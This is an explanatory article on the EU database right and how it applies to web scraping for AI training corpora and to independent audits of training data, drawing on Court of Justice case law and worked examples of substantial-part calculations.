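# The EU database right, web scraping for AI training, and independent audits of training data

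## What are the EU database right, a training corpus and a corpus audit?

The EU database right lets whoever has invested substantially in a database stop others from taking a substantial part of its contents. The European Union created this right in 1996, and it is separate from copyright. It has become relevant to artificial intelligence because developers, the companies and groups that train AI models, rely on scraping. Scraping is the automated collection of content from websites, and some of those websites are legally databases. The right may also affect outsiders who want to inspect what developers have collected.

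### Why the EU created the right

The right comes from the European Union's *Directive 96/9/EC on the legal protection of databases* (1996). A directive is an EU law that each member state has to write into its own national law. This one opens with sixty recitals, which are numbered statements of the reasons behind it. The main reason, given in recital 7, is that making a database takes a large investment, while copying one costs a fraction of that. Few companies will pay to build databases if competitors can take them almost for free.

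Copyright protects a database only where the selection or arrangement of its contents is original. Many useful databases don't meet that test, such as a telephone directory that lists everyone in alphabetical order. Even where the arrangement is original, someone can copy all the contents and use software to rearrange them without infringing copyright in the arrangement, as recital 38 acknowledges.

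National laws also differed. Sganga's *Sui Generis Protection of Non-creative Databases* describes how common law countries protected collections for the labour, or "sweat of the brow", that went into them, while continental countries generally required an intellectual creation. In 1990 half of Europe's online database services operated from the United Kingdom, where the law covered more databases and offered more certainty. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, asked for views in 1988 and proposed a directive in 1992. It rejected relying on copyright alone, because a common standard of originality would have lowered the standard too far in continental countries while still raising it in common law countries. Instead it proposed a fairly high standard for copyright everywhere and a new right to protect investment.

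The Commission's draft covered only "unfair" extraction and came with compulsory licences. The European Parliament replaced "unfair" with "unauthorised", and the Council, where the national governments sit, dropped the compulsory licences. As Sganga explains, the result was close to a property right, which a maker can enforce against anyone, not only competitors. This matters for AI because a developer that scrapes a recipe site does not usually run one. In *'CV-Online Latvia' SIA v 'Melons' SIA* (2021), the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, added the condition that the taking must put the maker's investment at risk.

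It is doubtful whether the right achieved its economic purpose. The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Evaluation of Directive 96/9/EC* (2018) reports that the Directive brought national laws into line, but that the right had "no proven impact on the overall production of databases in Europe". Officials also judged the right's costs moderate and saw little case for reform, so it stayed as it was.

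### Three layers of protection on one website

A website that collects restaurant reviews from its visitors, together with photographs, addresses and opening hours, can have up to three kinds of protection at once.

Each review or photograph can have its own copyright, and the threshold is low. Dinzinger, Heß and Granitzer (2024) note in *A Survey of Web Content Control for Generative AI* that as few as eleven words can be enough. The copyright initially belongs to the person who wrote the review or took the photograph, not to the platform that hosts it.

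A separate copyright can exist in a database, but only if the selection or arrangement of the contents is its author's own intellectual creation. A list of restaurants sorted by town and then by name is unlikely to qualify, but a critic's personal selection under unusual headings might.

The database right covers a collection if there has been a substantial investment in obtaining, verifying or presenting its contents. The collection need not be original. The European Commission's *Staff working document and executive summary* (2018) gives compilations of legal cases, listings of advertisements and databases of scientific publications as examples of unoriginal databases that can qualify.

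The layers are independent under Article 7(4) of the Directive, so permission for one does not cover the others. A developer with a licence from every reviewer could still infringe the database right by copying the reviews from the site, and the site's consent would not clear the reviewers' copyright. A reviewer who kept the right to publish elsewhere can give the same text directly to the developer, and the site cannot object because nobody has taken anything from its database.

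None of the three layers covers facts. Nobody owns a restaurant's opening hours, and recital 45 rules out any extension of copyright protection to "mere facts or data". Anyone may telephone the restaurants and compile the same list. The database right applies only when somebody takes the list, or a substantial part of it, from the person who already compiled it.

### The basic definitions

Article 1(2) of the Directive defines a database as "a collection of independent works, data or other materials". The items must be arranged in a systematic or methodical way, and users must be able to access each one individually. The restaurant site easily qualifies, since each review makes sense alone and a visitor can call it up by name. A novel or a film does not qualify, and Sganga notes that an unstructured accumulation of data doesn't either. This may be a problem for anyone who claims the right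 in unorganized scraped text.

Recital 41 defines the maker as the person or company that "takes the initiative and the risk of investing", and excludes subcontractors. If the restaurant site pays an outside firm to gather addresses, the site is still the maker and the firm gets no database right.

Makers can object to two acts, extraction and re-utilisation. Extraction means moving contents to another medium, permanently or temporarily, "by any means or in any form". Somebody who copies the reviews from the site's server to a laptop is extracting them. Re-utilisation means making contents available to the public, for instance by distributing copies or putting them online. The Court of Justice interprets both terms broadly. Both acts count only if they concern the whole database or a substantial part of it. A part can be substantial because of its volume or because it embodies a large share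 of the investment.

The right lasts fifteen years, counted from the January after the maker completes the database or first makes it public. A substantial new investment that changes the contents starts a new term. A constantly revised website could therefore in principle be protected indefinitely, which is one of the features critics have objected to most.

### No equivalent in the United States

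The United States has no such right, according to Emory Libraries' *Copyright for Data*. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Intellectual Property Protection for Databases at the International Level*, the country used to protect certain databases under a standard lower than creativity. The Supreme Court ended that in 1991, when it refused copyright to a telephone directory in *Feist Publications v. Rural Telephone Service*. Supporters of a new database law then tried and failed to pass it in four Congresses between 1995 and 2005, as the legal scholar Samuel Trosow records. The EU and the United States also submitted drafts of an international treaty, but the diplomatic conference of December 1996 ran out of time to discuss them, and years of further talks produced no agreement.

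An American company can therefore claim copyright in a dataset only if it selected or arranged the data with some originality. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (2023) discusses this possibility for training datasets. The company can also try to restrict copying by contract, but Henderson and Lemley (2024) warn in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* that some American courts will not enforce contract terms against copying that copyright law permits.

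Under Article 11 of the Directive, the database right belongs to nationals and residents of member states and to companies formed under a member state's law with a real base in the EU. Makers from elsewhere qualify only through a special agreement, which recital 56 ties to comparable protection in their own country. A company formed under American law therefore cannot normally hold the right in a website or a training corpus, but it can still infringe someone else's. An American developer that copies a Latvian company's database within the EU is in the same position as a European developer that does so.

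### From web page to training corpus

A training corpus is the collected and filtered data on which a developer trains a model. Much of it starts as ordinary web pages, and a page often passes through several hands on the way. One review page from the restaurant site might travel like this:

| Step | Who does it | Copy that results |
|---|---|---|
| Crawl: a program visits the site and downloads the page | Crawler | The page's code and text on the crawler's machines |
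| Store: the crawler packs the page into an archive and puts the archive online | Crawler | A public copy, plus one for everybody who downloads the archive |
| Extract text: software strips out menus and code | Dataset builder | A new file with the text of the review |
| Remove duplicates and filter | Dataset builder | A smaller version of the collection, which the builder may also publish |
| Train | Developer | The finished corpus on the developer's own computers |

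Dinzinger and colleagues point out that crawling and scraping always produce a local copy, whatever the purpose, and always need a legal justification under copyright. Under the database right, downloading part of a database transfers it to another medium, which is extraction if the part is substantial. Publishing the archive may also be re-utilisation.

The best-known public crawler is Common Crawl, a foundation that gives its archives away for any purpose, including commercial use. Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports that the crawler gathered 2.14 billion pages from 40.2 million hosts in two weeks. The foundation publishes the raw pages and, in separate files, their extracted text. As an experiment, it also placed its April 2026 archive on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data, alongside the usual copy on Amazon's servers.

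The next steps are clearest where a developer has published its methods, as the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American research institute, did in *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on its language model of that name. Ai2 started with 104 Common Crawl archives containing 252.6 billion documents. Filters for spam, length, repetition and language reduced these to 38.8 billion. Ai2 then deleted exact copies, near-copies and repeated passages, which left 9.7 billion documents, about one in 26 of the original number. It sorted these by topic and quality and drew its training mix from them, together with academic papers, computer code and other material. The order of the steps varies between teams, but removing duplicates is standard. All five corpora compared in *CORTEX* (2026) had duplicates removed.

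Two facts in these figures matter for the law. First, most copying happens at the start, because the crawler copies huge numbers of pages that no model ever trains on. Second, removing duplicates can obscure where a text came from. When Ai2 found near-identical documents on several sites, it kept the one with the latest crawl date, so the remaining copy of a restaurant review may come from a site that had only republished it.

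The crawler, the dataset builder and the model developer are often different organisations. *AICC* (2025), a paper about another web corpus, attributes FineWeb to Hugging Face and RefinedWeb to the Technology Innovation Institute, and both builders relied on Common Crawl. A dataset can also be built from another dataset. *MoganBert-TR* (2026), a paper about a Turkish language model, describes filtering the Turkish portion of FineWeb2 with the team's own filter and adding newer pages directly from Common Crawl's archives. The team applied most of its filters to the new pages in a single pass and saved only the cleaned result, so the number of copies depends on how a team writes its software. Ai2 both built its corpus and trained on it, reusing text that another project had already extracted and running its own crawler to collect academic PDFs.

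A developer at the end of such a chain has no defence merely because it never visited the restaurant site. In the 2004 case *The British Horseracing Board Ltd and Others v William Hill Organization Ltd*, the Court of Justice held that extraction and re-utilisation do not require direct access to the database. It also held that a maker who opens a database to the public can still object to both acts.

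### Corpus audits, and the two questions

A corpus audit is an examination of training data for safety, legal or quality problems by someone independent of the developer. An auditor might look for illegal images, private records or works whose owners had refused permission. Audits of public corpora have found serious problems. A developer's own cleaning is not an audit because it isn't independent. Ai2, for example, used two language models to find PDFs with sensitive personal information, such as bank statements, and removed 4.9% of the documents then in the pool. The work was careful, but Ai2 wrote the rules, applied them and reported the outcome itself. An outsider needs the data to check such work, and developers often don't release it. Ai2's earlier report, *OLMo* (2024), observes that even developers who release a model openly often withhold its training data.

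The database right therefore raises two questions. The first is whether the maker of a website can use it to stop developers from scraping the site for AI training. The second is whether anyone can use it to stop a corpus audit. Objections to an audit could come from the makers of websites whose contents are in the corpus, or from whoever built the corpus, if the corpus is itself a protected database.

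Article 7(1) of the Directive gives database makers a right "to prevent" certain acts, including copying, but the database right never entitles anyone to access. The nearest thing to a user's right is in Article 8(1), under which the maker of a publicly available database cannot stop a lawful user from taking insubstantial parts. That helps people who already have access. A developer that keeps its corpus on private servers can refuse to give an auditor the data without relying on the database right. Even if the right did not restrict audits at all, the auditor would still need another way to obtain access, such as a contract or a different law.

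## Which websites and training corpora does the right protect?

The database right protects a website or training corpus only if it is legally a database, its maker has invested substantially in it and has the required connection to the EU, and the fifteen-year term has not expired. The parties usually dispute the investment. For example, a blog and a job board can both be databases, but only the job board is likely to reflect the kind of investment the right requires.

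### Independent items that users can find

The Court of Justice explained the legal definition of a database in *Fixtures Marketing v OPAP* (2004), a dispute over a Greek betting company's use of British football fixtures. The items in a database must be independent, meaning that separating them doesn't reduce the value of their contents. The date, time and teams of one match are useful to somebody who knows nothing about the rest of the season, so each match counts as an independent item. In a 2015 case about Bavaria's topographic maps, the Court held that the geographical information in a map can also meet this test. IPPT's *Database Rights*, a digest of the case law, includes the 2015 case.

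The collection also needs some method of finding each item, such as an index, a table of contents or search software. The Court used this condition to separate databases from masses of information with no way to retrieve individual pieces. Under recital 21 of the Directive, the items don't have to be stored in any particular order. There is no minimum size, because the final text left out the European Parliament's suggestion of a "large number" of items. A website with a search box or category pages will nearly always pass.

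### Creating data and obtaining data

The right requires a substantial investment in at least one of obtaining, verifying or presenting the contents. The Court defined these terms in 2004. Obtaining means seeking out existing independent materials and collecting them. Verifying means checking their accuracy, when the maker builds the database and while it operates. Presenting means arranging the materials and making each one accessible.

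The Directive sets no minimum investment. An investment can be substantial in quantity, such as money or working hours, or in quality, which covers intellectual effort that is hard to measure. In *Protection for databases*, Beunen (2007) regards quality as a supplementary criterion, useful mainly for expert work that took little time or money.

Money spent on creating the contents does not count. Fixtures Marketing licensed the fixture lists of the top English and Scottish football leagues, which covered about 2,000 matches a season, for use outside the United Kingdom. It sued betting companies in Finland, Sweden and Greece that had no licence. The Court accepted that the lists were databases but refused them protection. Deciding who plays whom, and when, is part of organising a league. Once the league has decided, it has all the data and nothing to seek out. It has little to verify, apart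 from updating the list for postponed matches, and setting out the list is hardly separate from making it.

In *The British Horseracing Board Ltd and Others v William Hill Organization Ltd*, decided on the same day, the organiser of British racing lost its case against a bookmaker, although its database cost £4 million a year to assemble. Before it put a horse on the list for a race, the Board checked the horse's characteristics and the identity of its owner, its jockey and the person entering it. The Court treated these checks as part of creating the list rather than as verification. The Court's press summary, *Neither the obtaining, verification nor presentation of the contents* (2004), records that nobody disputed that the Board's database as such was protected. The claim failed because the Board had made no investment in the data William Hill used that was separate from creating them,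 so those data were not a substantial part of the database.

The Court reasoned that the EU had introduced the right to encourage systems for storing and processing existing information, not the production of new information. The rule matters most where one organisation controls the facts. A rival of the restaurant site can telephone the same restaurants. But only the league decides when Southampton play Arsenal, so if the fixture list had been protected, no competitor could have compiled the same information independently.

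An organisation that creates its own data can still qualify if it proves substantial spending on obtaining, verifying or presenting them, separate from the spending on creating them. Continuing checks or an elaborate search system might be enough. However, the line between creating and obtaining data is often unclear. Beunen describes how Dutch lawyers argued before 2004 about a "spin-off" theory, under which a database that is a by-product of some other activity may lack a substantial investment. In 1998 Dutch members of parliament asked the Minister of Justice about a short list of newly discovered stars. The Minister replied that the telescope was paid for to discover stars, not to list them. The Court's later test could lead to a different answer, because it depends on whether the astronomers found existing information or created new information. That is hard to decide here, since the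 stars already existed but nobody had measured them.

### Proving the investment

*Successful reliance on a database right* (Trapman and 't Mannetje, 2025) describes two judgments of the Arnhem-Leeuwarden Court of Appeal in the Netherlands that show how claims fail.

The webshop Tracpartz sells parts for old Japanese mini tractors. For each part, it lists the manufacturer's information and the other tractors the part fits. It had collected this information for almost fifteen years, according to van Gelderen, a Dutch intellectual property lawyer who commented on the case after the first judgment. The appeal court found that a competing webshop had copied the information, but Tracpartz lost in both courts. The judges held that Tracpartz had created the compatibility information for use in its own workshop, and that it had to show separately what it had spent on the database. The wages of employees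 who processed orders and kept track of which parts fitted which tractors didn't count. The appeal court suggested that if Tracpartz had combined the Japanese information with its employees' findings, arranged the whole and made it accessible, that work might have counted.

The result is open to question. Whether a part fits a tractor is already a fact before any mechanic tries it, so one could say that Tracpartz discovered existing facts. The database right does protect effort spent on collecting, checking and arranging facts, so Van Gelderen's statement to a newspaper that factual data carry no rights, "even if you have put effort into it", is too broad. But the maker must be able to prove that effort, and few small businesses keep accounts that separate it from their ordinary work.

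The other judgment concerned who counts as the maker of a database. A childcare contractor carried out some of the work on a Utrecht University research project about the development of Dutch children. Both sides agreed that the research data formed a database, and the contractor claimed to be one of its makers. The court rejected this claim because the university had made the investment and carried the risk of not finding enough money to maintain the database, while the contractor had only been paid for its work.

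### The maker's home and the fifteen-year term

Under Article 11, a company that has only its registered office in the EU must also have a genuine and continuing link with a member state's economy, so a letterbox company in Dublin does not qualify.

American companies normally cannot hold the database right, so a developer that scrapes an American job board doesn't infringe that right, but may infringe the copyright in individual advertisements or break the site's terms of use. Those terms can be stricter than a protected site's. Under Articles 8 and 15, the maker of a protected public database cannot use a contract to stop lawful users from taking insubstantial parts. In *Ryanair v PR Aviation* (2015), the Court held that these limits do not apply to a database without copyright or database-right protection, so its owner can restrict use by contract.

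An American group might obtain the right through a European subsidiary, but the subsidiary would have to take the initiative and the financial risk itself. Under the reasoning of the Utrecht judgment, a subsidiary that its parent pays to build a database is only a contractor. Selling the database to a European buyer is also unlikely to help. Article 11(1) does mention "makers or rightholders", but recital 56 refers only to makers, and an American maker has no right to sell.

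If a maker completes a database in March 2026, the fifteen-year term under Article 10 starts on 1 January 2027 and ends on 1 January 2042. If the maker first publishes it in 2030, the term starts again on 1 January 2031. Under recital 55, a thorough check of the existing contents can be a large enough new investment to qualify for another term. The maker must prove both the completion date and the new investment.

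Under these rules, a version of a website that went online in 2008 and never changed lost its protection on 1 January 2024. If new investment has since started new terms of protection, those terms cover only the later versions, so a developer that takes only the 2008 copy from an archive arguably does not infringe the right.

### Six kinds of website

The following table applies the investment rule to six common kinds of site, assuming that each has an EU maker.

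| Site | Spending that counts | Spending that doesn't count | Protected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job board | Collecting employers' advertisements, removing expired ones, search tools | Writing advertisements for its own vacancies | Probably |
| Property portal | Collecting listings from agents, checking them, map and search tools | Photographing and describing homes | Probably |
| News archive | Digitising, indexing and tagging old articles | Reporting and writing | Probably, if the archive work is large |
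| Stock photo library | Acquiring pictures from photographers, checking captions, adding keywords | Taking its own pictures | Probably |
| Question-and-answer forum | Checking and merging posts, tagging, search tools | Writing answers | Uncertain |
| Personal blog | Sorting posts into categories | Writing posts | Probably not |

The job board has the closest precedent, *CV-Online Latvia*, which concerned a database of employers' job advertisements that the company updated regularly. The precedent is limited because the Court of Justice of the European Union did not decide that the company had invested enough to qualify for the right. The Latvian court had assumed this in its questions, and the Court of Justice left the Latvian court to examine the point.

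Beunen discusses a 2002 Dutch Supreme Court judgment that is relevant to property portals. Estate agents had built an internal network of homes for sale and later put it on the internet. The newspaper *De Telegraaf* argued that the online version was a mere spin-off. The Supreme Court held that a maker does not have to show a separate investment for each use of a database, and that costs of the internal network, such as new computers for the agents, could count towards the public version. Commentators disagreed over whether the judgment rejected the spin-off theory altogether. The judgment predates the 2004 rulings, so it can't be relied on for the cost of creating listings, but its point about several uses of one database still seems sound. A portal that gathers listings from many independent agents has a stronger case than an agent who lists only homes they have photographed and described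 themselves.

News publishers have more difficulty claiming the right, because most of their money goes into reporting. In 2000 a Rotterdam court accepted the spin-off argument against newspapers that claimed the right in their websites. Today a publisher would do better to rely on its archive than on its current pages, because scanning decades of newspapers, correcting the text and indexing it by subject are separate from writing the articles. If the claim fails, the publisher usually still has copyright in what its journalists wrote.

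The forum is the hardest case because its users write the contents without pay. *Public Biological Databases and the Sui Generis Database Right* (Bernier, Busse and Bubela, 2023) describes a similar range among scientific databases. Some operators only host data that outside researchers contribute, while others also curate the data and make different datasets compatible. A forum that pays staff to check answers, merge repeated questions and maintain a system of tags resembles the second group, so its claim is stronger. If unpaid volunteers do that work, the company has less investment of its own to show. It still pays for servers and software, and the Court has referred to investment in the "setting up and operation" of a database. But a court might regard much of this spending as the ordinary cost of running a website.

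Bernier and colleagues point out that prospective users of a public database cannot tell whether the right applies, because that depends on information they don't have, such as how much the maker spent and on what. They recommend repealing the right, partly because this uncertainty discourages legitimate reuse. The problem is greater for people who run web crawlers, because they may crawl tens of millions of sites without knowing who made them or how.

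### Sensor data and public bodies

The Data Act, a 2023 regulation on access to data, is one of two other EU laws that prevent some organisations from using the right even if they meet the conditions. It deals with connected products, such as cars and household appliances, that record and transmit data about their use. Under Article 43 (reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 43 Data Act*), the database right does not apply to data obtained from or generated by such a product or a related service. According to recital 112, this is meant to stop companies that hold the data from using the right to obstruct users who want to see or share them. A carmaker therefore could not claim the right in recordings from its customers' connected cars, even if it had spent heavily on turning them into a training corpus for self-driving software.

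Article 43 mentions only connected products and related services, so it is narrower than the exclusion of databases of "machine-generated data" that EU Law Analysis (2024), a legal blog, describes. The Data Act's definition of a connected product, which the blog also quotes, leaves out devices whose main function is to store, process or transmit data, such as servers. A website's database therefore does not lose protection just because a server produced part of it. The rest of recital 112, reproduced by DATUREX, a German data protection firm, confirms that the right can still apply to data outside the Data Act. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments to the Act, which Osborne Clarke's *Changes made in the Data Act proposed by European Commission* (2025) shows alongside the existing text.

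Article 1(6) of the Open Data Directive of 2019 bars public sector bodies from using the database right to prevent the reuse of documents, or to restrict it beyond what the directive allows. A ministry can still be the maker of a protected database, but it can't use the right to stop a developer from copying published statistics that fall under the directive. The directive excludes some material on government websites, including documents in which third parties hold intellectual property rights, such as a photograph that a ministry has licensed from an agency.

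### Is a training corpus a protected database?

A developer that has built a corpus from other people's websites may want the same protection for it. Its strongest argument is the cost of crawling. Crawling closely matches the Court's definition of obtaining because a program seeks out and collects pages that other people have already written.

The later steps in building a corpus are harder to classify. By verification, the Court means checking that information is accurate, which filtering out spam and deleting duplicates don't do. Checking that captions match their pictures would be closer. Indexing documents and sorting them by topic, as Ai2 did for Olmo 3, is a form of presentation. Since one kind of investment is enough for protection, a developer that spent a lot on crawling may not need to classify the other steps.

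The right can cover a corpus that its developer keeps private. Article 10 starts the term when the maker completes the database and provides separately for publication, so unpublished databases must be able to qualify, even though the Court has linked the right to the growth of an information market, which a corpus on private servers never reaches. The right also doesn't depend on owning the contents. This matters because, as Henderson and Lemley observe, AI companies have no strong claim to own the content they train on, most of which they took from the internet without permission. Nor does the Directive expressly require a maker to have collected the contents lawfully, so on its wording, a corpus could infringe other makers' rights and still be protected itself.

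A more serious obstacle is that users must be able to find individual items. Developers usually store text in large files called shards, each holding many documents. If every document has an identifier and an index records its location, anyone with the files can retrieve it, and the corpus is probably a database. The version used for training is often different. Software converts the text into numbers, joins documents end to end, cuts the result into blocks of equal length and shuffles them. Somebody looking for one restaurant review would have to search the entire collection. If being searchable by computer were enough, almost every digital file would pass and the Court's condition would exclude nothing. The indexed corpus is therefore much more likely to qualify as a database than the shuffled blocks.

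Synthetic data, text that an AI model generates for training other models, has an even weaker claim to protection. A developer that uses its own model to write a million mathematics problems has created them, so the cost doesn't count. The cost of discarding problems with wrong answers may not count either, if a court treats this like the Board's checks on horses and riders. Buying synthetic data from another company is different, because the data already exists when the buyer obtains it. The position is less clear when a model rewrites existing web pages in a cleaner style, because a court could regard this as presenting old material or as creating new material.

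How these arguments work out depends on who built the corpus:

- **Common Crawl.** The archive is very probably a database, because Common Crawl publishes an index that gives the location of each page in its files. Collecting billions of pages is also a clear case of obtaining. But Common Crawl is an American foundation, so it has no database right under Article 11. Anyone may copy the archive without infringing a right of Common Crawl's, although the makers of European websites inside it keep theirs.

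- **A corpus built in the EU.** LAION, a German non-profit, used Common Crawl's archives to build LAION-5B, a list of more than five billion links to web images with their captions. Each entry makes sense alone and users can look it up. LAION also used a model to remove captions that didn't match their images, which resembles verification. It has a plausible claim, but only its own spending counts. Common Crawl paid for the crawling, so LAION would have to show that downloading, filtering and arranging the data took a substantial investment in themselves. A European developer that ran its own crawler could claim the cost of the crawling too.

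- **A private American corpus.** A company such as OpenAI may spend far more than LAION on collecting and cleaning data, but if the American company is the maker, it has no database right in the result and cannot use one against an auditor. A European subsidiary would change this only if it had financed the corpus at its own risk.

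## What counts as taking a substantial part?

To object to copying, the maker of a protected website must show that somebody took the whole database or a substantial part of it, or took small parts so often that they added up to a substantial part. The Directive sets no percentage for what is substantial. Article 7(1) lets a court assess the part "qualitatively and/or quantitatively", so the maker needs to succeed on only one of these measures.

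### Volume and investment

The Court of Justice explained both measures in *The British Horseracing Board Ltd and Others v William Hill Organization Ltd*. The Board's database held details of over a million horses and gained about 800,000 new or changed records a year, according to *British Horse Racing Board v William Hill Organization Ltd* (2005), the English Court of Appeal judgment that ended the case. William Hill used a tiny part of the data, mainly the lists of runners, on its betting website.

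The quantitative measure compares the volume of data taken with the total volume of the database. This gives a rough estimate of investment, because a large share of an expensive database's contents probably accounts for a similarly large share of its cost. Under the qualitative measure, a court looks directly at how much the maker spent on obtaining, verifying or presenting the items taken, so even a tiny part can be substantial if it cost enough.

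Neither measure depends on how useful the data is to the person who takes it, because the Court of Justice ruled out the value of the data as a criterion. Under recital 46, the database right should not create a new right in the data itself, and a test based on the data's value would come close to doing so. The English judge who first heard the case in 2001 had taken the data's usefulness into account, which is understandable because bettors need to know which horses are running. Swan Turton's *William Hill website infringed database right in race information*, a law firm's note on that judgment, explains that the information's importance to the bookmaker strongly influenced the decision.

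The part William Hill took was too small to be substantial by volume. It was not substantial by the qualitative measure either, because the Board had spent money only on creating that data. When the case returned to England, the Court of Appeal decided that the right did not protect the official lists of runners, so it did not need to consider whether William Hill had taken a substantial part. Neither court gave a figure for what counts as substantial.

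### The comparison is with the website, not the corpus

In *Apis v Lakorda* (2009), the European Court of Justice held that the size of the database receiving the material is irrelevant to whether a substantial part was taken. Otherwise, a company could make its copying lawful by copying from more people. Apis and Lakorda both sold electronic databases of Bulgarian law. Apis claimed that former members of its software department had founded Lakorda and copied more than 22,000 documents, or 82.5% of Apis's legislation module. Lakorda denied copying anything unlawfully, and also argued that Apis's modules were not a substantial part of Lakorda's own system. An AI developer might make a similar argument, that any single website is a negligible part of its training corpus.

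The following example uses invented numbers. A property portal has 1,000,000 listings. Its maker spent €400,000 on collecting them, €400,000 on verifying them and €200,000 on presenting them. A crawler copies 900,000 of the listings, which make up 0.001% of a training corpus. The table compares this crawl with two smaller ones for the same corpus.

| Listings copied (invented) | Share of the site | Investment in those listings | Share of the corpus | Substantial part? |
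|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900,000 | 90% | About €900,000 | 0.001% | Yes |
| 20,000 chosen at random | 2% | About €20,000 | 0.00002% | Probably not |
| 20,000 that used up half the verification budget | 2% | About €212,000 | 0.00002% | Probably |

In the last row, the listings account for €200,000 of the verification budget and 2% of the other €600,000, which is €12,000. This could happen if the portal sent inspectors to certain homes and used software to check the rest. The 20,000 listings then make up 2% of the site but account for €212,000, or 21%, of the investment. A developer that filters for quality may be more likely to select such listings, and it has no way of knowing how much the portal spent on them.

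In *Apis v Lakorda*, Apis argued that 2,516 unpublished court decisions, which it had obtained with the courts' permission, were a substantial part of its case-law module because they were so valuable. The Court accepted that material from sources closed to the public might be substantial, but only because of the resources Apis had spent collecting it, not because it was rare. A database of official documents that anybody can read gets the same protection if collecting and arranging them was expensive.

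It is less clear whether the qualitative measure concerns the amount invested in the part taken or that part's share of the total investment. The Court has referred to the "scale of the investment" in the part taken. Comparing the cost of the part with the cost of the whole seems the better reading. If the amount alone were enough, even a random 2% of a database that cost €100 million could be substantial, because it represents €2 million, which is a large investment by most standards. Nearly any sample from an expensive database would then be substantial, and there would be little reason to compare volumes at all.

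The result can also depend on what a court treats as the whole database. Apis sold its legislation and its case law as separate modules. The Court held that the amount taken from a module should be compared with that module alone if it is itself a database with its own substantial investment, and otherwise with the entire collection. Selling a module separately isn't enough to show that it meets this test. Suppose that all 20,000 listings in the random sample had instead come from a section of 25,000 holiday homes. The crawler would have taken 2% of the portal but 80% of the section. A developer that crawls for one topic or one language could easily take a large share of one section, so makers have a reason to argue that each section of their site is a separate database.

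### What counts as extraction

According to *Apis v Lakorda*, extraction takes place when the contents are stored on another medium. In the example, the crawler has extracted 90% of the portal as soon as it has stored the 900,000 listings, even if filters later delete most of them. Storage in a computer's working memory also counts, so a developer can't deny extraction merely because it processes pages in memory and never saves the originals. In some countries, however, the length of storage may affect the damages it has to pay.

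The amount taken can differ along the chain from crawler to developer. Suppose a dataset builder downloads the 900,000 listings, keeps 30,000 of them and publishes those. The crawler and the builder have each extracted 90% of the portal. A developer that downloads only the published dataset has received 3%, so the portal has a much weaker claim against it, unless the portal spent an unusually large amount on those 30,000 listings.

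The Court also held that extraction does not depend on the taker's purpose, whether that is to build a competing database, a different database or something else, commercial or not. Nor does it depend on whether the taker modifies or rearranges the contents. Converting listings into numbers and shuffling them for training is therefore no defence to the earlier copying. A court wouldn't need to decide whether the trained model contains the listings, because copying them into the corpus is already extraction. Purpose may still be relevant to the harm test, the separate condition that the taking must put the maker's investment at risk.

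Consulting a database on a screen and transferring items from it after assessing each one can be extraction, just as downloading can. The European Court of Justice held this in a case summarised in its *Press Release No 67/08* (2008). The University of Freiburg had spent €34,900 on a project to list the 1,100 most important German poems from 1730 to 1900, and had published the list online. The publisher Directmedia used the list as a guide when choosing poems for a CD-ROM. It considered each poem individually, left some out, added others and took the texts from its own digital collection. Of the CD-ROM's 876 poems from 1720 to 1900, 856 were also on the university's list. The Court left the German court to decide whether Directmedia had taken a substantial part. The 856 titles are about 78% of the list, but any two selections of famous poems will naturally overlap to some extent.

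Under this judgment, a developer that uses a language model to assess every page before adding it to a training dataset is probably still extracting the pages it keeps. A developer that uses somebody's directory of recommended websites to decide where to crawl might also be extracting the directory, even if it downloads every page directly from the recommended sites.

**Taking from someone else's copy.** Taking data from a third party's copy can still count as extraction. William Hill got its information from newspapers and a subscription service that received data from the Board. 5RB, a London barristers' chambers, notes that these intermediaries had licences from the Board. The English judge and the Court of Justice both rejected William Hill's argument that it could not "extract" information that someone else had already taken out of the database. According to the Court's press summary,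 the maker also keeps its right when it has authorised particular companies to distribute the data. If the property portal licenses its listings to a partner site, a developer that scrapes the partner site can still be extracting from the portal's database.

The maker still has to prove that the data came from its database. Lakorda said it had used official journals and public websites, but Apis pointed out that Lakorda's product contained the same editor's notes, hyperlinks and references to English translations as its own. The Court held that shared features like these can be evidence of extraction, unless there is another explanation, such as a common source. Even if both products contain material from a source closed to the public, that is only circumstantial evidence, since the competitor may have gone to the same source. With web data, the best evidence is usually the address that a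 crawler records for each page. Without it, a maker may be unable to prove much, because several portals can advertise the same flat in identical words.

### Reading a database is free

Consulting a database for information is not an infringement if the maker has given others access to it, even paid access, as the Court held in the Directmedia case. But a browser has to copy a web page temporarily to the reader's device to display it, and this copying is a transfer. Under recital 44 of the Directive, displaying contents on a screen needs the maker's permission only if it requires the transfer of all or a substantial part of the database to another medium.

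Somebody who opens ten of the portal's million listings hasn't transferred a substantial part of the database, so they don't need permission under the database right. An interactive map that loads every listing into the visitor's browser transfers a substantial part, but a maker who designed the map that way has presumably given visitors permission to use it.

A crawler opens pages one at a time, as a reader does, and each page on its own is insubstantial. But the crawler keeps the copies, which together make up 90% of the portal. The freedom to read every page therefore does not include copying them all. An AI system that opens a few listings to answer one user's question is much closer to a human reader, provided it doesn't build up a collection as it goes.

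### Small takings that add up

Article 7(5) also prohibits "repeated and systematic" extraction or re-utilisation of insubstantial parts if it conflicts with the normal exploitation of the database or unreasonably prejudices the maker's legitimate interests. This prevents somebody from copying a whole database in small portions and claiming that each was insubstantial.

The Court of Justice interpreted Article 7(5) narrowly in the racing case. Small takings infringe it only if together they reconstitute the whole database or a substantial part of it, or make that much available to the public, and thereby seriously prejudice the maker's investment. William Hill's acts were repeated and systematic because it took data for every race, but they could never have added up to a substantial part of the Board's database, so the claim failed. The Society for Computers and Law article *Court of Appeal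 Cuts Back the Legal Protection for Databases* calls this test "clearly a high threshold".

Periodic crawling probably meets the repetition condition. Mondaq's *Opinion of the Advocate-General of the European Court of Justice*, a note on the non-binding advice that the Court received in the racing case, explains that taking data at regular intervals, such as weekly or monthly, is repeated and systematic. Whether the extracts together make up a substantial part depends on how the crawler chooses its pages.

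Suppose a crawler copies 2% of the portal's listings every month, and the listings don't change. If it copies the same 20,000 each time, it never has more than 2%. If it copies a new random 2% each time and keeps everything, some listings will repeat, so its expected share after *n* visits is 1 − 0.98ⁿ. That is about 22% after one year and 52% after three. At some point the collection becomes a substantial part, although no court has said when.

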